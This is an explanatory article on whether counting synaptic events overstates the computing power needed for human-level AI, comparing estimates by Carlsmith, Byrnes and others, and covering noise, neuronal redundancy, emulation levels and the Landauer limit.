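# Is brain-like computation efficient for human-level AI on silicon? Noisy synapses and redundant neurons

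## How the brain is turned into a computing estimate

People often base estimates of the computing power needed for human-level AI (an AI that performs cognitive tasks about as well as a person) on the human brain, because it is the only known system that can do everything a human mind does. The usual method is to count the brain's synapses, the junctions at which nerve cells pass signals to each other, estimate how many signals reach them every second, and convert each signal into some number of arithmetic operations on a computer. Researchers have published figures of this kind since the 1980s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made well-known forecasts of when hardware would match the brain.

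A common objection is that these estimates overstate how much computation is needed. Synapses are unreliable, and many of the signals that reach them have no effect. Many neurons also carry much the same information as their neighbours. A digital chip adds and multiplies reliably, so a program might skip the work of coping with noise and repetition. Whether it could, and how much computation that would save, depends on what the noise and repetition do for the brain and on what the estimates count.

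### Neurons, spikes and synapses

An adult human brain holds about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and a similar number of other cells. A typical neuron has a cell body, a tree of dendrites that receive signals, and one long axon that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage called the membrane potential. When this voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse called a spike runs down the axon. To a first approximation, a neuron fires either a full spike or none.

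The axon ends in many branches, and each branch meets another neuron, usually on a dendrite, at a synapse, where a thin gap separates the two cells. A spike arriving there lets calcium into the end of the axon. The calcium can make small sacs called vesicles merge with the membrane and release a chemical called a neurotransmitter into the gap. The neurotransmitter binds to receptors on the far side and pushes the receiving neuron's membrane potential up towards its threshold or down away from it.

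A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. Carlsmith (2020) calls it a "spike through synapse" in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The report contains the most careful estimate based on counting synapses. The synaptic weight is the average size of a synaptic event's effect on the receiving neuron. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and neuroscientists think these changes are a large part of how the brain learns.

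The calcium often fails to trigger release. Each vesicle has only a certain chance of emptying when a spike arrives, and this release probability varies widely. A textbook chapter that Carlsmith cites puts the average for a single release site anywhere from below 0.1 to above 0.9. The same spike at the same synapse can therefore produce a large effect, a small one or none. Extra release sites make a synapse more reliable but require more material, and the brain contains both single-site and multi-site synapses. If a synapse has one release site with a probability of 0.3, it releases nothing for 70% of arriving spikes. With ten such sites acting independently, it releases nothing for only about 3% (0.7^10).

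Single neurons are noisy too, so repeating a stimulus produces a somewhat different train of spikes each time. Brains often represent a quantity by the joint activity of many neurons, which is called a population code. For example, each neuron in a group might fire most for one direction of arm movement and less for directions further from it. The direction can't be determined from one cell, because a middling response fits two directions and noise blurs both, but it can be determined from the whole group. Neighbouring cells in the group respond to nearly the same directions, so the information they carry overlaps. Because of this redundancy, one could remove some of the cells and lose little information. Redundancy also lets random errors cancel when a later stage adds up the responses, to the extent that the errors are independent. Adding more cells helps less when two neurons' fluctuations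 tend to rise and fall together under the same stimulus (a noise correlation).

### Operations, precision and three kinds of efficiency

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Most authors write these large figures in shorthand, with 1e15 for a 1 followed by fifteen zeros. In 2020, a V100, a processor popular for AI work, cost about $10,000 and performed up to 1e14 FLOP/s. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with a budget of about $1 billion, performed about 4e17 FLOP/s.

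Operations also differ in precision, the number of bits that represent each value. A standard FLOP uses 32 bits and a half-precision one uses 16, while 8 bits can represent 256 levels. Noise limits how many levels of a signal anything downstream could distinguish, and therefore how much precision is useful. The neuroscientist Christof Koch put the useful resolution of a neuron's membrane potential at 6 to 7 bits, and the published estimates for a synapse that Carlsmith collects range from a fraction of a bit to about five bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit operations would be adequate. His estimate therefore already allows for some noise, but by lowering the precision of the operations rather than their number.

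Besides FLOP/s, a computer needs enough memory to store the values it works on and enough memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch those values. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes enough memory and communication to keep all the arithmetic units busy, so his figures do not show which actual machines could do what the brain does.

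"Efficient" is often used loosely in this dispute. It can refer to performance per operation (operation efficiency), per joule (energy efficiency), or per unit of training data or training compute (learning efficiency). A system can do well on one and badly on another. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman play after about 5 million games against itself, far more than any human could play in a lifetime, so its learning efficiency was poor regardless of how much compute each move took. Training can also take far more compute than running the trained system. ResNet-152, an image classifier, took about 1e19 FLOP to train and uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture, a billion times less.

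Unreliable synapses show how easy it is to confuse one ratio with another. Carlsmith suspects that the brain has so many of them largely because resources are scarce and a more reliable synapse needs more release sites. Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist whom he consulted, told him that some people explain the noise by energy efficiency but that nobody has proved it. Even if noise is a worthwhile trade-off for tissue that runs on about 20 watts, we can't infer how many operations a chip needs for the same result, because chips and synapses need different resources to be reliable. Likewise, showing that a program can drop half its operations does not show that the brain was wasting energy.

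### Copying the brain and matching it

Using the brain as a model for a computer can mean two different things. Brain emulation reproduces the brain's mechanisms at a chosen level of detail. A functional match performs the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, by any method.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between emulation and simulation. A model is an emulation only if it produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original, while a model that merely produces the outputs is a simulation. For example, a language model trained on one person's diary may imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent an answer. A true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. A functional match is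 easier to achieve than either, because it doesn't have to reproduce any particular person's outputs, only produce outputs that are as good. Carlsmith's example tasks are solving a described software problem in code within an hour, reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week, and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours.

For emulation, the cost depends almost entirely on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, worked through a ladder of levels. These are some of the rungs, with the figures as Carlsmith reports them:

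| What the model tracks | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|
| Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons (an "analogue network population model") | 1e15 |
| Individual spikes (a spiking neural network) | 1e18 |
| The chemistry of metabolism (the "metabolome") | 1e25 |
| States of protein complexes | 1e27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 1e43 |

The top and bottom of the ladder differ by 28 orders of magnitude, and the entries were meant to be very rough. Carlsmith points out that the figure for spiking networks does not fit the method used elsewhere in the chart, since the inputs he lists (1e15 entities, 10 FLOP each, 1,000 time steps a second) multiply to 1e19. An informal poll at a workshop on emulation placed the necessary level somewhere between spiking networks and the metabolome, but people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample. Zanichelli and colleagues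 quote the 2008 range as 1e15 to 1e30, which leaves out the molecular extreme, and they agree that nobody yet knows which level a faithful emulation requires.

On the website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the same team (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) currently estimates that a human-scale simulation would need about 10 exaFLOP/s (1e19 FLOP/s) and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. Their estimates rest on two reference models. The simpler one uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, which add up their inputs, slowly leak charge, and fire at a threshold. The other divides each neuron into five electrical compartments and gives its synapses short-term dynamics. Neither includes long-term changes in synapses, so neither could form a new memory. The estimates also vary between sources. For a mouse brain, the website gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s and the full report gives about 0.1, which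 is at least fifty times lower, so the human figure may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Counting synaptic events

Carlsmith asks how much computing power would be enough to match the brain's function. His main approach, which he calls the mechanistic method, is to model the brain's mechanisms only in as much detail as task performance requires. He reasons that what happens inside a cell can affect the rest of the brain only by changing the signals the cell sends out. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

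He begins with the number of synapses. The brain has roughly 1e11 neurons, each with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, for a total of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses.

The next factor is the rate at which spikes arrive. Some human neurons can fire more than 300 times a second in short bursts, and older estimates often assumed an average of 10 or even 100. Carlsmith thinks 100 is too high, mostly because spikes use so much energy. Lennie (2003) used the cortex's energy supply to estimate an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. Even with assumptions chosen to minimise the energy needed per spike, the estimate rose only to 0.94. Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 more than the whole body. Electrode recordings tend to show higher rates, but they may over-represent the most active cells; one estimate is that more than 90% of the neurons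 in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second. If the true average were nearer 10, which he considers possible, the upper end of his range would rise tenfold.

The last quantity is the number of FLOP per synaptic event, which the science constrains least. The low figure is 1, because in the simplest model an event only raises or lowers the receiving neuron's membrane potential by the synaptic weight, which a computer can reproduce with one addition. (Artificial neural networks usually multiply each input by a weight before adding it, but a spike is either there or not, so there is nothing to multiply.) The high figure of 100 covers an estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who allows 40 FLOP for the way an event's effect builds and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves some room for complications that nobody has yet identified.

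| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| Synaptic events per second | 1e13 | 1e15 |
| FLOP per synaptic event | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 1e13 | 1e17 |

Random release of neurotransmitter barely changes this estimate, which counts every spike that arrives at a synapse, whether or not the synapse then releases neurotransmitter. A program can imitate the randomness by drawing from a simple probability distribution, and Carlsmith expects the draws to take little computation. However, De Schutter thought it was an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in more complicated ways.

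The sum also assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed time steps, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. For 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, that makes 1e18 to 1e19 updates a second, and at Carlsmith's firing rates no more than one in 10,000 would coincide with a spike. This probably accounts for much of the gap between his range and the 2025 website's figure of 1e19. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a program which computes only when events occur would cut the requirement by several orders of magnitude, although the gain shrinks in dense, highly active networks and existing software rarely supports the technique. This saving doesn't depend on whether synapses are noisy, and Carlsmith's figure already includes it. Attributing the whole difference between a silicon-friendly design and a clock-driven simulation to the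 brain's wastefulness would therefore wrongly include a saving that comes from the simulation method.

Besides processing synaptic events, a brain model must compute whether each neuron fires. It may need to do this a thousand times a second or more, so the computation required can rival that for synapses even though there are far fewer neurons. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the study, allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which over 1e11 neurons again comes to between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s. The upper figure is enough to run a Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the flow of ions through the membrane, but he expects that many computational neuroscientists would find that much detail unnecessary. Computation inside the dendrites could raise these estimates.

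The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate. Carlsmith calls learning a significant source of uncertainty, though several models of it fit within the same range, and some of the processes involved are slow enough that they may need fewer operations than ordinary signalling. He makes no separate allowance for the brain's other signals (diffusing chemicals, non-neuronal cells, direct electrical contacts between neurons). These are slower than spikes, less precisely targeted or rarer, so they are unlikely to account for most of the computation, though he does not say they are unimportant.

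### What the estimate supports

Carlsmith checked the range against other methods. One starts with the computation needed to approximate the job of one part of the nervous system and scales it up to the whole brain. Moravec estimated that the retina, the neural tissue at the back of the eye, performs 1e9 calculations per second. The brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or another measure, which gives 1e12 to 1e15. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, when it does more than that. Neural networks trained to predict the retina's output need far more computation, and scaling them up gives 1e16 to 1e20. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that his main range is too low, because nobody has shown that the job requires networks of that size. Another method derives an upper bound from the brain's energy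 use and the Landauer limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase information.

Carlsmith puts the chance that a suitably programmed computer could match the brain's performance with 1e15 FLOP/s at over 50%, and the chance that it would need more than 1e21 FLOP/s at under 10%. These probabilities are his personal judgements. His training is in philosophy, the more than 30 experts he consulted disagreed among themselves, and he suspects that the people willing to talk to him leaned towards low estimates. The right software may be very hard to create, and training it would take far more computation than running it.

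These estimates do not measure the minimum computation needed. Carlsmith compares the exercise to planning a bridge when only one bridge of the kind exists. Counting 100,000 bricks in that bridge shows that 100,000 are enough, but not how few would do, because you have studied one example and not the theory of bridges. His arguments for lower numbers include noise and redundancy, which suggest that a model of every neuron and synapse "might be overkill", and the constraints on evolution, such as limited space and energy and the inability to restart the design. The case for higher numbers rests on the expectation that biological computing will prove extremely complex, highly efficient, or ill-suited to digital hardware. He finds the case for lower numbers stronger, but adds that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is necessary.

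One of Carlsmith's advisers, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, was less sure that the brain's computation tells us nothing about the minimum a machine would need. He expected the brain to perform at least some tasks in a nearly optimal way, using most of its resources. If so, a machine that must match the brain on *every* task can't use much less computation than the brain, even if it saves a lot on other tasks. Savings on playing chess or classifying pictures would then be weak evidence about the total. Carlsmith did not investigate Christiano's claim.

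### The argument from noise and overlap

The case for a lower figure can be set out in four steps:

1. Synapses are noisy. A spike often fails to release transmitter, and when it succeeds the effect varies.
2. Neurons overlap. Many of them carry information that others carry too.
3. Silicon needs neither the noise nor the overlap, because digital arithmetic is reliable and a chip can store a value once.
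4. So human-level AI needs less compute than brain-based estimates say.

The conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that the estimates include operations for noise and overlap. This is clearly true of overlap in Carlsmith's count, which includes every synapse in full, however many others do the same work. It is less clear for noise, because he counts almost no operations for random release. The larger saving from reliable parts would have to come indirectly, if the brain uses extra neurons and synapses to average out the noise and a chip could do without them. The argument also draws a conclusion about operations from facts about tissue, where energy and space are scarce. The size of the saving is also unspecified. A factor of two would make the conclusion true but barely change an estimate that already spans four orders of magnitude.

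There are three views on these premises. On the savings view, they are correct, and a silicon-native method, an algorithm built around what digital chips do efficiently, could match human performance with far fewer operations than the brain-based count. On the efficiency view, noise and overlap are the efficient way to compute, so a better design could remove little waste. On the learning view, a system needs noise and spare capacity to learn but may be able to shed them after training.

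## The case that silicon can skip much of the brain's work

The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that "synapses are noisy, and silicon isn't," according to the notes of their conversation. Meister thinks the brain spreads a single variable over many neurons, probably because one cell would be too unreliable. If he is right, a program might store the variable once and calculate with it directly. Carlsmith thinks that treating groups of neurons as units could bring the compute requirement below his range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, possibly far below it. He writes that with more time, he would have investigated this idea first.

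Evolution also worked under constraints that engineers don't face. A brain has little space and energy, its neurons are slow, and it has to grow and maintain itself. The human genome can encode no more than about a gigabyte, which is too little to specify 1e14 connections one by one. A computer can be bigger, run faster and use more power, and its designers can start again from scratch. Carlsmith suggests that if we understood the brain's overall principles, much of what it does, even internally, might be fairly easy for a computer. This is a reason to expect that silicon can do with less computation, but it doesn't tell us how much less.

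Leaving out whole regions of the brain would save less computation than one might expect. The cerebellum, which helps control movement, contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, and a few people born without one reportedly have nearly normal intelligence. But it makes up only about 10% of the brain's mass and uses less than 10% of its energy. It may also hold a similarly modest share of the synapses, which account for most of the computation in many estimates. Carlsmith expects some human tasks, perhaps neurosurgery or calligraphy, to depend on the cerebellum.

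### Byrnes's estimate

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like learning algorithms, has made the most explicit attempt to put a number on the savings view. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), he estimates how much computing power it would take to run an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He assumes that people have known how to build such a system for about three years and have had time to make it efficient. His main estimate excludes training.

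He starts with Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second and lowers the top to 1e14. He thinks the upper figure of 1e15 synapses comes partly from assuming that every neuron has thousands of synapses, as pyramidal cells do. Pyramidal cells are the main excitatory cells of the cortex, but most of the brain's neurons are of other kinds. He also thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess for the average synapse than 1.

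Next, Byrnes allows 1 FLOP per event, while Carlsmith allowed up to 100. Byrnes cites a model of dendrites in pyramidal cells, which he sums up as "basically just some ANDs and ORs". A chip could do such simple logic with much less than one FLOP per event. Byrnes strongly suspects that dendrites do other things too, so he treats the model as only suggestive.

Finally, he takes off "a really big factor, like maybe a factor of 100" for running the brain's learning algorithm directly on a chip instead of simulating neurons. He says he is stating this without justification.

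| Step | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's range | 1e13 to 1e17 |
| With at most 1e14 synaptic events per second | 1e13 to 1e16 |
| With 1 FLOP per event | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| After the further cut of 100 | 1e11 to 1e12 |

Byrnes settles on 1e14 FLOP/s as "a very conservative upper bound", using the top of his range before the unexplained cut rather than the last row. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card for gaming PCs, comes close to this at about 8.3e13 FLOP/s. He gives a 75% probability that one gaming PC with this card would be enough, and 85% that one high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run the system at a fifth of human speed or better. He also thinks the card has enough memory and memory bandwidth, because he argues separately that an adult brain stores surprisingly little information.

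When Byrnes wrote, 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had given a median estimate of 3e17 FLOP/s for human-level AI five years after its first demonstration. He considered this at least 3,000 times too high, though he noted that the question set a much lower standard than matching von Neumann and that a large, inefficient model might meet it.

When people propose a cleverer way to organise intelligence, Byrnes usually concludes that the brain already does it or does something better. Dropping functions such as smell might save a factor of two, but he expects larger savings from running the brain's algorithm on silicon instead of neurons. The same program, compiled for two different processors, can run much better on one of them, and he thinks the brain's algorithm may likewise suit silicon better. For example, he believes the whole cerebellum is a workaround for slow nerve signals,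 which a chip wouldn't need. Even if he is right, removing it would probably save little energy, because the cerebellum accounts for only a modest share of the brain's energy use.

Byrnes's only evidence from an actual AI system is OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3. He estimates that one pass forwards and backwards through the model takes about 3e11 FLOP and compares it with a thought lasting 0.3 seconds. If the cortex performs 1e14 FLOP/s and a tenth of it handles language and abstract concepts, the thought uses 3e12 FLOP, ten times as much as the pass. A reader of the post put the GPT-3 figure at 8e11 FLOP and the brain's total between 1e13 and 1e14 FLOP/s. With those figures, the result ranges from GPT-3 being about four times as efficient as the brain to the brain being nearly three times as efficient as GPT-3. The comparison also assumes that a pass through GPT-3 accomplishes about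 as much as a human thought, which Byrnes offers only as a vague analogy. At best, it supports rough parity, which is far short of a hundredfold saving.

Byrnes lists several ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, and will compensate with larger machines. The brain's operation count would then underestimate the computation AI needs. In June 2024 he corrected parts of his argument about memory but kept both probabilities.

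Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, goes further than his 2023 post and guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch as well as run it. He thinks large language models could never do this because they use the wrong kind of algorithm. He expects researchers to discover a different one, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and points to the human cortex as proof that it exists. He cites the 2023 post for the computing requirement, so his newer claim rests on the same arithmetic plus his opinions about how the brain works. The claim is also hard to test against existing systems because nobody has the algorithm he describes.

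### Calculators, games consoles and processors

Byrnes supports the factor of 100 with an analogy. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It could also multiply them by simulating the chip inside a pocket calculator, tracking thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors from moment to moment, but that would take orders of magnitude longer. On this argument, counting synaptic events to estimate how much computation AI needs is like counting the calculator's transistors to estimate how much computation multiplication needs.

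In December 2025 he added an example with real figures. The Super Nintendo games console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz (3 million clock ticks per second). A programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to make his program keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, whose clock was a thousand times as fast. Yet 25-megahertz PCs could already play the console's games in the 1990s with imperfect imitations, some of which needed patches for particular games. Another program, which simulated old machines down to each transistor, couldn't run the 1972 game *Pong* at normal speed even on the fastest computer available in 2011.

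Carlsmith offers two similar calculations. A V100 processor has about 2e10 transistors and ticks about 1e9 times per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume that matching it takes one FLOP per transistor per tick, or 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, so that estimate is about 200,000 times too high. He also describes a simulation of the 6502, a processor that originally ran at 1 megahertz. The simulated chip ran at only 1 kilohertz on a computer with a 1-gigahertz clock, so each simulated cycle took about a million of the computer's cycles.

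These cases show that a count of a machine's parts can far exceed its useful computation, but the size of the gap depends on the level at which one copies the machine. Measured by clock speed, the good-enough Super Nintendo programs needed about eight times the original, the perfect imitation a thousand times, and the transistor-level simulation of the 6502 a million times. Applying this to the brain requires knowing whether a synapse is more like a transistor or more like an adding circuit. If a synaptic event corresponds to one flip of a transistor, 1 FLOP per event is far too high, but if it corresponds to an addition that the brain's algorithm needs, there is nothing to cut. Carlsmith admits that he wouldn't know how to get from 2e19 to 1e14 for the V100 without understanding the chip. He adds that an estimate could also be too low, because a model that leaves out the wrong details might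 not perform the task at all.

The analogy also assumes that a simple higher-level description exists. A calculator has one because engineers designed its circuits to carry out multiplication. Rosa Cao, an expert Carlsmith consulted, pointed out that digital computers get their speed and reliability by ignoring much of what physically happens inside them. A transistor's exact voltage doesn't matter as long as it is clearly high or clearly low. Neurons evolved without any need to keep their physics separate from their function. A simple algorithm may still describe the brain's activity, but we can't infer from the calculator that one exists, or how much shorter it would be.

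### Home computers and insect brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the dangers of AI, has claimed much larger savings. In a discussion that Byrnes quotes, he said a superintelligence could probably run human-equivalent intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human engineers eventually managed it on a home computer from 1995, though getting close might take them a hundred or a thousand years.

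A home computer of 1995 ran at roughly 100 million clock ticks per second. Even at the low end of the brain-based range, 1e13 FLOP/s, each tick would have to replace about 100,000 synaptic events. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim, and he reports a good objection to the one about the 286. A program following a video feed must perform at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame, and that alone exceeds what the chip can do. The 286 can also address only 16 megabytes of memory, which Byrnes suspects is too little to hold what a human-level system needs to know.

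Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and brain efficiency, quotes Yudkowsky in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* as saying that the brain's software won't be even 1% as efficient as the theoretical maximum, before counting any gain from faster or more precise parts. If so, better software could reduce the computation needed more than 100-fold. That is about the size of Byrnes's cut but comes from a different source, since Byrnes expects little gain from a better algorithm. Cannell rejects Yudkowsky's claim. He thinks Yudkowsky misunderstands the physical limits on computing and underrates what a synapse does, and he compares each synapse to an analogue circuit that multiplies and adds.

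Paul Christiano said in 2018 that a program can play chess much better than any human with "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain". Before anyone had written such programs, chess seemed to draw on the whole of human intelligence. Christiano thought that science makes better use of the brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. He suggested that a mind no smarter than a crow might beat humans at science if it were designed for it.

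Byrnes checked the chess claim roughly. He guesses that a network in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself, needs fewer than 50 million parameters (adjustable weights), while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. That would make the program at least 20 times smaller by stored size. But it may still do more operations per second, which is the measure at issue here. A network of this type applies most of its weights at each square of the board. If it used all 50 million at all 64 squares, evaluating one position would take about 3 billion multiplications, and the program evaluates many positions before it moves. A billion synapses that each receive one spike per second handle a billion synaptic events per second.

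Computers can play chess with far less computation than a human brain uses. In a more extreme example from Carlsmith, multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head takes an enormous number of spikes, but a computer does it in one FLOP. Such large savings are unsurprising, because evolution never selected brains for long multiplication or board games. He thinks recognising objects by sight, such as food and predators, is a fairer test. A human-level AI would also have to do such tasks.

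### Ten bits per second

Measurements of human behaviour seem to offer stronger support for the savings view. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates how much information people take in or express during tasks with a clear standard of success. For example, an advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters per second. Because English text is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question), so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

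Other activities give similar results. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and a recent record holder inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Some estimates for speech, reading and recognising objects are higher, at roughly 30 to 50 bits per second, but most of the results Zheng and Meister collected are between 5 and 20.

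The senses supply far more. One cone, a light-detecting cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second. The 6 million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion, around 100 million times the rate of a person's behaviour. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person's behaviour, assuming a few spikes per second with 2 bits in each. At Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the figure would be 0.2 to 2 bits per second. But the brain has tens of billions of neurons, so the gap between what they can transmit and what behaviour expresses is still a puzzle.

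Zheng and Meister ask why the brain needs billions of neurons to process 10 bits per second. They see plausible reasons for the large numbers in the "outer brain", which handles fast, detailed signals from the senses and to the muscles, but know of none for the "inner brain", which works with the few bits that control behaviour. Meister told The New York Times (2024) that the result was "a bit of a counterweight to the endless hyperbole" about the brain's power. A supporter of the savings view could go further and argue that the inner brain's work doesn't need billions of neurons, and that a computer could do it with a small fraction of the operations.

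But a small output can take a lot of computation to produce. Finding out whether a very large number has a factor below some limit may take a computer years, though the answer is a single bit, yes or no. ResNet-152, an image classifier, performs about 1e10 FLOP to sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories, and its answer contains at most 10 bits. Carlsmith makes a related point about the number of bits that a computation erases. To factorise the product of two primes, a computer in principle need not erase any information, because each product corresponds to exactly one pair of primes, but it still needs many operations to find them.

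The limit of 10 bits per second applies to how fast a person can express decisions, not to how much work goes into each one. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then chooses among 32 legal moves has produced five bits. Zheng and Meister have found a real puzzle about why brains contain so many neurons. One possible explanation is that many neurons wastefully repeat the same work, and another is that the brain needs them because choosing the right few bits out of a billion is hard.

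### Counting the same saving twice

Carlsmith's low estimate of 1e13 FLOP/s includes one operation per synaptic event and almost nothing for randomness, so there is very little to subtract for noise.

A hypothetical synapse releases transmitter for 30% of arriving spikes, and each release raises the receiving neuron's membrane potential by 10 units. A program that imitates the randomness has to draw a random number for every spike and then add either 10 or nothing. A program that ignores the randomness can skip the draw and add the average effect, 3, every time. It still has to do an addition for the 70% of spikes that the real synapse would fail to transmit, because the average spreads the effect evenly over all spikes. It therefore needs one addition per arriving spike, which exactly matches Carlsmith's low figure.

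Suppose, for illustration, that drawing and checking the random number takes 9 FLOP and the rest of the synaptic event takes 1. A simulation that includes the randomness then needs 10 FLOP per event, or 1e14 FLOP/s at 1e13 events per second. Dropping the randomness cuts this to 1e13 FLOP/s. Dividing by ten again because synapses are noisy would give 1e12, but it would count the same saving twice. Likewise, noise may justify using 8 bits instead of 32, but an estimate in 8-bit operations already includes that saving.

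An emulation that updates every synapse at fixed time steps leaves much more to remove. With 1e15 synapses, 1,000 updates per second and 1 FLOP per update, it needs 1e18 FLOP/s, the same as Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a spiking network. Dividing by 100 has a very different meaning for this estimate than for Carlsmith's:

| Starting estimate | FLOP/s | FLOP per synaptic event | FLOP per event after dividing by 100 |
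|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time steps (1e15 synapses, one spike per second each) | 1e18 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Carlsmith's high end | 1e17 | 100 | 1 |
| Carlsmith's low end | 1e13 | 1 | 0.01 |

A hundredfold cut still leaves the time-step emulation 10 operations per synaptic event, so a better program could plausibly achieve it without losing any events. Most of that saving would come from skipping silent synapses, not from ignoring noise. At Carlsmith's high end, the same cut leaves 1 FLOP per event, which is his low allowance. At his low end, it leaves one operation for every 100 events. Unless its operations were much simpler than a FLOP, the program would then have to skip 99 of every 100 events or process events in groups.

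It might be possible to cut the low figure if the brain uses many neurons to carry one quantity. Carlsmith counts every synapse, so replacing such a group with a single value would be a saving the figure doesn't already include. The case therefore depends on overlap between neurons, and noise matters mainly as a possible reason for that overlap. If 100 neurons carry the same value in order to average out their noise, replacing them with one saves a factor of 100 in total, with no further saving for removing the noise.

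Byrnes's factor of 100 covers everything that a direct implementation might leave out, not just noise. But when he chose 1 FLOP per event over Carlsmith's 100, he had already assumed that a program could ignore most of the detail inside synapses and dendrites. The factor of 100 may count some of the same savings again, and he doesn't say what else it would remove.

His conclusion about the graphics card doesn't need the second cut, because 1e14 FLOP/s is already close to what the card can do. It depends much more on the number of events and the 1 FLOP allowed for each. At 1e15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not to be enough, the same work would take about 12 of these cards, and at the top of Carlsmith's range it would take about 1,200. These figures assume that the cards reach their full rated speed, which the reader who questioned the GPT-3 comparison also disputed, because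 graphics cards reach that speed only when they multiply large, dense blocks of numbers, and the brain's connections are sparse.

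## The case that the brain is already close to efficient

The brain's noisy synapses and redundant neurons, which look wasteful, might be the most efficient way to compute with cells. Jamadar (2025), a review of the brain's metabolism, describes the brain as organised to minimise energy use while maximising computation. Jacob Cannell makes a much stronger claim in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong. He puts the brain's power at about 10 watts and argues that this is within roughly a factor of ten of the least that physics allows for a computer of its size. On that view, unreliable synapses are part of an efficient design. The essay covers energy, size, speed and circuits, but it does not directly address what Cannell calls software efficiency, meaning how well the brain's learned algorithms suit important tasks.

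### The Landauer limit

A computer erases a bit when it resets a stored 0 or 1 and keeps no record of which it was. Ordinary arithmetic does this all the time. If a chip adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the 7, it has no record that the inputs weren't 2 and 5. Landauer's principle, which Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) applies to the brain, sets a minimum energy of kT ln 2 for each erasure, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature this is about 3e-21 joules, so a brain that uses 20 joules per second can erase at most about 7e21 bits per second.

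If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can do at most 7e21 FLOP/s, and it could be doing far less. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) estimates 1.2e21 logical operations per second for the cortex, but only by assuming that single protons moving inside ion channels each perform one operation at the Landauer limit. This estimate is about a million times the 1e15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain, and it is the rate that the cortex's energy use would allow if the assumption were true.

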